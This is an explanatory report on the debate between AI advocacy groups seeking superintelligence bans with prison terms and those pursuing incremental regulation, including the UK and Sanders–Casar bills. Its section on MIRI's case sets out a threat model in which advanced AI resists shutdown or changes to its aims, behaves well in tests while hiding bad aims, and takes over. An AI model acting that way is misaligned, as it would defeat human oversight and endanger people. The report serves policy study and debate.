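# Bans and criminal liability for AI versus incremental reform: the strategic debate among advocacy groups

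## The groups, their demands and how the split arose

Many advocacy groups want governments to reduce the risks of advanced AI but disagree about what to ask for. Some want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others pursue incremental reform, which means winning limited rules that legislators will accept now and building on them. Both sides direct their demands mainly at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both also think such models could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them.

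That shared worry separates them from critics who reject bans altogether, such as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a science and technology policy think tank. When two members of the US Congress announced a bill to outlaw superintelligence in September 2026, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, answered that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the gravest risks remain speculative, and that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage. The groups that want more safety have a narrower disagreement about which demands to make and when.

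### The range of demands

The weakest demand is for voluntary commitments, public safety promises that no law compels a company to keep. They usually take the form of a safety framework, a document in which a developer describes the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Even the incremental groups consider these commitments inadequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wrote in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

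A disclosure law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, without forbidding development. California's SB 53 was the first such law in the United States. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it still decides what to commit to. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), however, the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards.

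A binding standard with approval before release would take that choice away from the company. A regulator would set the minimum standard, and a developer could not release a model until the model met it, much as drug makers cannot sell a medicine until a regulator clears it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed an international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could approve or refuse both the release of models and new training runs above a certain size.

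*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), comes close to this from the incremental side. It would cover only developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their frameworks would have to meet federal minimums on five kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Current state laws do not guarantee the second check. ARI relies on repeated examination and does not propose a licence for every release. However, it has separately urged the Trump administration to require security reviews before release, with federal contracts at stake for companies that fail them, according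 to index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*.

Strict liability applies after harm has occurred, and lets victims recover their losses in court without proving carelessness. If a model helped an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, a strict rule that covered such misuse would let the hospital recover its losses from the developer, even if the developer had tested the model with care. PauseAI asks for something close to this when it proposes to hold model makers liable for crimes that other people commit with their systems. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* recounts that California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, sought to make companies liable if their models caused serious harm. This was weaker than strict liability because the bill tied companies' duties to reasonable care. The place of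 strict liability in the order is debatable because it forbids nothing, and a developer confident in its product might prefer it to a licence.

A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to development, usually until rules or safeguards exist. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have stopped the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their safety could be guaranteed. It set the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. Today's leading models far exceed that threshold. In a later version, PauseAI (2025) dropped GPT-4 from its main demand and called for a temporary pause on training "the most powerful general AI systems".

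The most far-reaching demand is a ban, a law that forbids developing or deploying a class of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The strongest bans carry criminal liability, which means the state can prosecute and punish people or companies that break them. The main US example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. A post that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* put the penalty at 20 years in prison. Marcus takes an intermediate position. He opposes a permanent ban by one country alone, but thinks a temporary pause of some years may be necessary and wants a government agency for AI.

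### Who campaigns for what

ControlAI, a non-profit that works in the UK and the US, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence and puts most of its effort into persuading legislators. It has briefed more than 300 of them in the US, UK, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and counts over 100 UK lawmakers as supporters. It has also drafted bills for the UK and the US, according to its *About Us*. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

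The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based in Berkeley, wants all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. It would prefer to do this through a treaty. Its staff published a draft in November 2025, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses for general readers. PauseAI also wants a treaty, signed by every UN member state, but says individual countries, above all the US, can and should pause now.

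Stop AI wants a permanent ban on "smarter-than-human AI", which it equates with artificial general intelligence. This is a lower threshold than the superintelligence that ControlAI wants to prohibit. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares Stop AI's civil disobedience to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and contrasts it with AI safety advocates' traditional approach of working with laboratories and think tanks.

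Among the incremental groups, Encode has helped pass the most laws. It formally sponsored SB 53, helped pass the New York and Illinois laws, and organised the coalition that defeated a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI rules. The moratorium would have relied on preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Encode's *Our values and priorities* describes its approach as pragmatic: the group accepted compromises on SB 53 to get a bill that could pass, then lobbied in Illinois to restore an audit requirement that industry had removed in California. The Secure AI Project, another policy group, co-sponsored SB 53.

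ARI's *Our Priorities* lists a wide range of targeted measures, from whistleblower protection to tests for dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy non-profit, has a separate policy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, whose agenda leans towards national security. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include tighter export controls on AI chips, a registry of the most advanced chips and identity checks on customers of advanced models. The two sides' demands on computing can conflict. The Action Fund wants more federal money for American chip factories and ARI wants faster permits for data centres, but PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting advances in computing hardware, because cheaper computation would make a ban on training harder to enforce.

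Several groups and people support both bans and incremental reform. The clearest example is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the best-known call for a prohibition on superintelligence. In February 2026 it also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI safety rules at federal and state level, and it helps fund Encode. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has endorsed ControlAI's campaign. Encode, which favours incremental reform, has also supported prison terms. It helped pass the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish deepfake pornography, so any objection it may have to criminal law does not apply in every case.

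The groups' positions also overlap on the power to stop developers. ARI's plan would let senior federal officials temporarily halt dangerous development. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court for an extension, and a judge could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. FLI's prohibition would stay in force until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely. FLI would therefore require a case for safety before development could proceed, whereas the government would have to show danger to sustain an emergency halt under ARI's plan. ARI comes somewhat closer to FLI's position by proposing that work also stop during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate.

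### How the split became visible

MIRI came to support a ban slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky then concluded that aligning such a system would be a problem, and the institute spent most of two decades researching how to do it. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their work, or anyone's, would succeed in time. In 2023, after ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to AI, MIRI shifted much of its effort to warning people about the danger.

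In 2023 the movement still looked united. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners signed it, and so did the heads of the leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They could all sign because it described a danger without proposing a policy. In March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had published a more specific open letter, which called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

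The 2025 statement did propose a policy: a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. FLI launched the statement on 22 October (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025), a little over three weeks after California enacted SB 53. FLI's announcement, listed on its site as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former aide, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is FLI's president, said he had personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign, but none did.

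Not every signatory saw the statement as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," and saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading puts the statement closer to a licensing system than to the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Tegmark's two camps and the replies

Tegmark took the missing signatures as evidence that people who care about AI safety had split into two camps. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build the technology regardless, because of market competition, weak regulation or China, so they prefer that their own company or country get there first. Camp B would not race at all, because its members think superintelligence would be uncontrollable or would leave humans powerless or extinct. Tegmark added that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while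 Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines. He did not think a person's employer determined their camp, since someone at a leading company had told him that they would have signed if they had not feared the professional consequences.

The scheme fits the company heads better than the campaign groups. Encode and ARI want binding rules, which would put them in Camp B, but neither makes a ban on superintelligence its central demand. The 2025 statement showed a clearer divide between executives and campaigners than among the campaigns.

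Other members of the AI safety community objected to the division. One feared that naming two sides would deepen the divide, and disliked being asked to pick a side when the question was whether a particular belief was true. A supporter of the statement replied that the conflict already existed. The supporter said the earlier alliance had lumped together people trying to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it, and that only preventing it would leave everyone alive.

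A related complaint was that a choice between A and B cannot describe the range of opinion. This has some support from a small poll within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Of 39 voters, 13% wanted artificial general intelligence never to be built, 26% wanted some form of pause now, 21% wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or threshold was reached, and 31% preferred other regulation. The voters chose to take part and included none of the movement's large donors, so the poll is weak evidence of where the movement's money goes.

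The most practically important objection came from people who hold parts of both positions. One argued for seeking strong global coordination while investing in safety in case coordination fails, and added that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. PauseAI partly agrees, since it wants a global pause because it does not expect companies or countries to hold back for long while rivals continue. The two sides disagree about what a cautious company should do in the meantime.

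Some people declined to sign because of the wording. An OpenAI employee said the statement was too vague to base a law on, since nobody has agreed on what superintelligence is or how working on it differs from working on AI in general. The employee also predicted that a ban would push development into secrecy. Campaigners do define superintelligence differently. FLI means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while ControlAI means AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Tegmark replied that political will comes first and legislators settle the wording afterwards. Another critic, who had signed the 2023 statement, objected to requiring public support and did not want such an important decision to depend on polls or a vote.

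The argument continued through 2026. In November, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at top AI companies. Amodei then proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, which went well beyond the statement he had signed in 2023. Safety experts replied that his plan would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), and Casar held to his demand: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

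## The case for demanding a ban now

Campaigners developed the argument behind Casar's demand long before he announced his bill. They reason that companies are trying to build superintelligence, that present methods would probably produce a system nobody could control, and that the loss of control would be irreversible. They conclude that advocates should ask for a law that stops anyone from building such a system, since disclosure rules and company promises do not. MIRI's *The Problem* defends this reasoning most fully.

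### The premises

MIRI starts from the claim that AI will not stop improving at human level. Programs that play the board game Go lost to the weakest professionals, and about a year later they beat the strongest every time. AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players after three days of training, without having seen a human game. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can add chips far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain. AI that helps design better AI would speed up progress further.

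MIRI next argues that a system able to complete long, difficult projects will pursue its aims stubbornly. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about its opponent but always plays to win, and changes its plan whenever the opponent blocks it. A much more capable system pursuing a real-world result in this way would tend to resist attempts to switch it off or change its aims, because either would make that result less likely.

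This would matter less if the aims were the right ones, but MIRI expects them to be wrong because engineers do not write them. Engineers run an automatic process that adjusts the model until its outputs score well, and they have no reliable way to check what it has learned to pursue. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but also gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste helped people survive and reproduce until they invented junk food. The comparison shows that selection can produce unintended aims, but not how often training does so, and MIRI accepts that training is much less random than evolution.

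MIRI thinks engineers could not correct such faults by trial and error, as they normally do, because the decisive test comes when a system first has a real chance to take over. Before then, a system with bad aims has good reason to behave well, so its behaviour in tests reveals little. MIRI's minimum estimate of what humans would face is the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than normal and do about 200 years of work in a week. It concedes that experiments would not speed up as much as thought. Such a system could kill people without hating them, for example by putting the planet to other uses, as builders kill the plants on a construction site. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

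The last premise is that only a worldwide policy would work. If one company recognised the danger and stopped, less cautious rivals could continue. MIRI thinks oversight by the US and a few close allies would fail for a similar reason, since a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. It therefore wants an effective worldwide ban. As a first step it proposes an "off switch", which would require governments to identify the developers, track the chips, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites and settle who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will attract people who do not support a ban, because governments could also use it in smaller emergencies. So even MIRI has an intermediate demand, but unlike a disclosure law, it would give governments the means to stop development.

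### Where incremental reformers disagree

The conclusion depends most on how likely a loss of control is, whether it would be permanent, and whether the measures that would prevent it are the ones advocates should ask for.

A ban could be justified even if the risk of extinction is far below 90%. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, which would justify a very burdensome law. However, a lower estimate does limit how long a ban can last before its harms exceed its benefits. Readers discussed this trade-off in the comments on Soares (2025), *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. If only people now alive matter, and safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, then each year of delay means the deaths of people it could have saved. One commenter described a rule that follows from this, which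 is to accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Under that rule, someone who put the risk at 25% would accept at most 25 years, even if the delay removed the risk entirely, but MIRI thinks alignment could take several generations of researchers. The commenter rejected the rule because it ignores everyone who might live in the future, and counting them makes a long delay much easier to justify.

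Another disagreement is about what researchers could do with AI short of superintelligence. A second commenter favoured a delay of about ten years before anyone builds "wildly superhuman" AI. In the meantime, developers would do useful work with tightly controlled systems at or somewhat below the level of top human experts. MIRI considers it unsound to rely on unaligned systems for something as complex as alignment research. A reformer who thinks controlled systems can help has a reason to prefer strict developer standards over a halt that might last for generations.

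Few incremental reformers would claim that a disclosure law prevents superintelligence, but this is an objection only to the weakest reforms. A regulator with the power to refuse approval could stop a dangerous model just as a ban could, at least within its own country.

The final step in the argument is a judgement about politics. Someone can think a worldwide halt would be best and still expect a campaign for one to fail, or to produce a harmful version. A commenter who took the 25% view compared the call to stop AI with Iranian leftists' confident demand that the Shah's regime should end. The commenter thought the leftists had a point, but that the regime could end in so many ways that the demand was a poor one to broadcast. Soares and the leaders of ControlAI have tried to answer such doubts.

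### Soares on courage

Soares argues that modest demands can sound insincere, because listeners may wonder why people who really thought AI would kill everyone would propose a bill that requires annual reports. He believes this hurt California's SB 1047, though a friend who helped draft the bill thought it had failed for being slightly too controversial. He also thinks listeners notice embarrassment. At one dinner he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

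His main evidence comes from requests for endorsements of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People they had a slight connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

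Soares admits that the evidence is filtered. Few of the famous people he and his co-author emailed without an introduction replied. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Seven people is a very small sample, and Soares and his co-author chose whom to ask. Above all, praising a book commits a person to much less than voting for a ban. The responses are reasonable evidence that some security professionals will take a blunt warning seriously, but they do not show that such warnings get laws passed.

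One critic in the comments instead attributed the friendlier mood in Washington to politicians noticing that AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that open warnings had helped change the mood. Later events fit both accounts. In September 2026 Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence.

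A former skeptic at PauseAI gave Soares more direct support. This campaigner had tried campaigning on copyright, expecting people who joined over other issues to become concerned about extinction later. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The campaigner now wants extinction to be prominent in everything PauseAI does. Recruiting activists may differ from persuading a senator, but the episode suggests that a more familiar message is not always more effective.

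Others replied that audiences differ. One commenter with experience speaking about AI risk distinguished between claims that listeners accept, reject or have never considered. The commenter warned that treating a disputed claim as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and discourages them from raising their real objections. They still favoured stating the danger plainly, while acknowledging which parts might surprise people. Soares largely agreed. He uses "courage" to mean naming the problem one actually fears, and he thinks a person can do that politely while inviting disagreement.

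His account of the people who draft modest bills is harder to defend. He suspects that many choose topics they expect to be acceptable, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, when they worry more about superintelligence. But he also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of what was needed. Someone with that view can ask for a modest bill without hiding a greater worry about superintelligence.

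### Alfour on what legislators know

In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign, divides lobbying into getting attention, giving information, persuading people to care and getting them to act. He considers persuasion the easiest part, because legislators want to stay alive like everyone else. Most policy groups, he says, act as though it were the hard part, and so they worry about the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians will seriously discuss. Most of the legislators he met had never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about extinction. He cites the 112 UK lawmakers who had backed ControlAI's campaign by early 2026, and argues that policy groups should inform every legislator before turning to practical compromises.

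If he is right, incremental groups are settling for less before they have found out what legislators would accept. Critics doubted that the signatures prove this. One counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the supporters. Another argued that informing legislators may be enough to get them to sign a statement, but that they would have to accept the campaigners' whole view of the danger before passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour answered that ControlAI plans a series of public actions of increasing difficulty. His campaign is therefore incremental in what it asks of each legislator, though its final demand stays the same.

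Some people who know the argument well still hesitate to support a ban. One commenter found the case for danger quite solid but disliked the control over hardware, software and possibly private life that a thorough ban would need, especially when distrust of governments is growing. Briefing people like this on extinction risk would not address their objection.

Alfour also criticises people who do technical safety research or quieter policy work. He believes the AI safety community keeps inventing respectable alternatives to telling the public and politicians about the risk of extinction, a tendency he calls "the Spectre". Several readers replied that ControlAI relies on the work he dismisses. One noted that Ben Lake, an MP who supports the campaign, spent much of a speech on superintelligence discussing experiments by Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. Campaigners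 may need such research most when legislators ask for evidence of the danger.

### Whether tactical silence is lying

In 2023 Connor Leahy, now ControlAI's executive director, and Gabriel Alfour made a harsher accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had met many people who wanted AI development to stop but thought this infeasible, so these people argued publicly only for what seemed achievable. Leahy and Alfour said that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the motive.

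Leahy and Alfour also thought it was bad strategy to favour a halt only in private. Whenever they called for one, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed. They blamed this partly on public support for responsible scaling policies, an early kind of safety framework. Company leaders could present these policies as the moderate choice and a moratorium as extreme. Leahy and Alfour believed that if everyone who privately favoured a halt said so together, it would no longer look like a fringe demand.

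The most popular reply objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a $20 hourly minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20. Another reader suggested that many people had not called for a halt because they did not believe in one. If campaigners treat silence as proof of dishonesty, they will accuse people who simply disagree with them.

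Leahy and Alfour said the "loudest silence" on the question was that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher associated with the scaling policies, but he published his view at almost the same time. He wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly, but that governments were unlikely to adopt one without clearer evidence of danger. He was less sure about a pause in the West alone, because chips would keep improving and might let developers catch up faster afterwards, and because work might move to countries with laxer rules. He instead favoured national safety requirements that would often slow development in practice.

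The accusation is stronger against Sam Altman, who had once written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When senators asked him in May 2023 about his worst fear, he first talked about jobs and then, when pressed, said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". One reader called this a lie of omission. Some people in the safety community leave out something similar. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a commenter complained about colleagues who would stop AI if they could, but who tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The person who had made the comparison with Iran admitted to sometimes doing this, and now tries to say more often that companies should not be building the technology.

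An animal advocate objected more broadly that other social movements would have achieved little if they had refused to compromise or to work with people's existing views. A supporter of the post answered that those movements asked people to correct an injustice, whereas this one asks them not to kill everyone, including themselves. The advocate replied that even with higher stakes, the aim is still to choose the strategy most likely to work. That seems right, so the argument from honesty cannot settle which law to request. It does give reformers a reason to state their larger aims while they work for smaller ones.

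### How the pro-ban groups differ

Groups that want to halt development disagree about how much to stop, for how long and by what means.

| Group | What would stop | When it could resume | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | When developers can make them safe and keep them under democratic control | Lawful protest, lobbying and a treaty |
| Stop AI | General-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above | Never | Civil disobedience |
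| FLI | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | A public statement and a broad coalition |

Stop AI wants a permanent ban because it thinks no experiment could ever prove that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever. MIRI, by contrast, expects that people could in principle build AI without today's defects. PauseAI leaves open whether its pause should be permanent, but says it should never end if alignment turns out to be impossible. PauseAI also requires democratic control, so a proof of safety would not be enough to end the pause. It considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control.

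The groups also differ in how much AI they would stop. PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Stop AI would destroy existing general-purpose models and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would first limit training to 10²⁵ operations and later lower the limit to 10¹², which it likens to the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The comparison is mistaken because the limit is a total, while Watson's rating counts operations per second. A modern graphics card performs 10¹² operations in under a second, so the lower limit would outlaw almost every neural network, including the specialised tools that Stop AI says it would allow. The group has also described its demand differently, with its interim leader telling a local radio station in November 2025 that it wanted a permanent global ban on superintelligence,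 according to KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025).

PauseAI and Stop AI split over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who founded Stop AI in 2024, had both been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Stop AI rules out violence but blocks company entrances. It hopes to draw 3.5% of the population, about 12 million people in the US, into peaceful protest. The 3.5% figure comes from research on campaigns to overthrow governments, so it is doubtful whether it applies to passing a technology law. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, served a two-week sentence after a Stop AI sit-in at OpenAI's headquarters. She told Democracy Now! that her reasons included surveillance, job losses and suicides, which she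 blamed on existing AI.

FLI has attracted far more support, with over 50,000 signatories according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Its one-sentence statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public approves. This helps explain why one signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, although Russell had said it was not a ban in the usual sense. FLI also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's summary in Hardin, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", goes further than either figure.

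*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

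## How ban bills with prison terms would work

In September 2026, legislators put forward two bills to ban superintelligence, the Sanders–Casar bill and a British bill that Alex Sobel presented to Parliament on 8 September. ControlAI drafted the British text with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Both bills include long prison terms for individuals, but they differ in how they define superintelligence and in how early in development a crime begins.

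### What the UK bill would forbid

The May 2026 draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the UK's security because it can neutralise, circumvent, subvert or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare machines with human intelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Sobel told MPs such a system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

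Under this definition, a system that outperformed every mathematician and lawyer would not be superintelligence unless it could also defeat the state. A program that could only break into police and military networks might qualify.

Because nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the army, most of the draft's practical effect would come from its rules on "precursors", meaning resources, skills and research aims that bring superintelligence closer. The Home Secretary would have to list certain precursors in regulations and could add others.

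| Precursor | What the Home Secretary must list | Main rule | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses how much and for what; every supplier reports suspected offences | A civil penalty, or two years in prison for deliberately concealing information |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take set precautions against improving these skills | A fine for neglecting the precautions; life in prison for deliberately improving a skill |
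| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may intentionally engage in it | Life in prison |

The precautions would include filtering harmful content out of training data and making sure training does not reward the listed skills. They would apply to any "material" improvement, which is one that an expert in testing AI would consider a meaningful increase in ability.

The rule on automated research applies only if the AI system determines or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved these before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore keep using AI in its research if someone approved each stage. The draft does not require that person to understand what they approve. It disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the dangerous skills, but it has no matching rule for research,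 so a manager who approved every plan without reading it might keep the company within the law.

### Who would be guilty under the UK bill

A person or company could commit the main offence intentionally or recklessly. The intentional offence covers work designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Facilitating includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted to build superintelligence.

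This makes the offence very broad. If a security firm trained a model to break into networks on its own, so that clients could find their weaknesses before criminals do, the firm would appear to commit the intentional offence. The draft rules out the defence that the work was meant to bring benefits. The prohibition also binds the Crown, so the same limits would apply to a defence ministry that wanted AI to design drones without human direction.

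The draft also rules out a defence based on codes of practice or self-regulatory commitments that no law requires. A frontier developer could therefore follow its own published safety framework exactly and still be guilty.

The reckless offence requires a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. The accused must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

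A presumption would make the first part much easier to prove. If a company trained a better programming model and the model also became much better at hacking, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk. The draft does not specify whether the company could rebut this. Prosecutors would still have to prove the second part, but a relevant failure to take the required precautions would be enough unless there was evidence to the contrary. The court would also consider any extra precautions, except those for managing the risks of a superintelligence after someone had built it, such as a containment system.

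Individuals could also be guilty of a company's offence. The draft would treat anyone who was wholly or partly responsible for the offence, or who took part in the work, as having committed it. To avoid liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected what a project was for and kept working on it would probably fail this test.

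### Penalties and the September version

An individual convicted of the main offence could receive up to life in prison. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with a further daily fine if the offence continued. When sentencing, the judge would have to consider the offender's seniority, any steps they took to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated.

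The court would also have to order the destruction of the relevant models, training data, code, computers and copies, unless investigators needed them as evidence. Destroying the computers along with the model would make it harder for the company to start again.

Before any trial, ministers could order a company to suspend work if they reasonably believed that it was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that the work could contribute to superintelligence. If a dangerous skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, they could issue an emergency order even to a company that had broken no rule. The order could last six months, longer than the 72 hours that ARI's plan would allow without going to court, and ministers could renew it after giving Parliament their reasons.

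ControlAI published the bill on 7 September, the day before Sobel presented it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons quotes a definition from Sobel's version that differs from the one in the May draft by one word, "capability" instead of "capabilities". His version also keeps the controls on precursors, the new criminal offences and the duty to seek an international ban. Pinsent Masons describes the penalties only as large fines or imprisonment, so the life term and the turnover formula are certain only for the May draft.

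In that draft, the clause setting the fine for neglecting precautions mistakenly refers to section 13(7), which places a duty on the minister, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. The bill is unlikely to become law in any form because the government will not support it. However, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security risks.

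### What the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar published a summary of their permanent ban. It defined a system as superintelligence if it met either of two tests. The first was that it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second was that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

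The first definition seems to have narrowed by the time the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) described it as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report in Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), also described a system that "exceeds" human ability and did not mention one that matches it. The change matters because many researchers use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a system that equals people at most tasks, and OpenAI's president had already suggested that one of the company's products might qualify.

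The second definition resembles the British one, since both concern a system's power to overcome human authorities. The first has no British equivalent and could outlaw a system for being very capable, even if the system posed no threat to the state.

According to Stan, the bill would immediately pause other advanced AI, covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. PauseAI proposed the same threshold in 2024, a tenth of the one in ARI's plan. Today's leading models far exceed it, so the pause would stop work at every frontier developer. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause would have to build up the department to end it.

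After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor models for dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and supervise their removal. It would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. For AI below the level of the ban, the bill would create the kind of licensing system that PauseAI has long requested.

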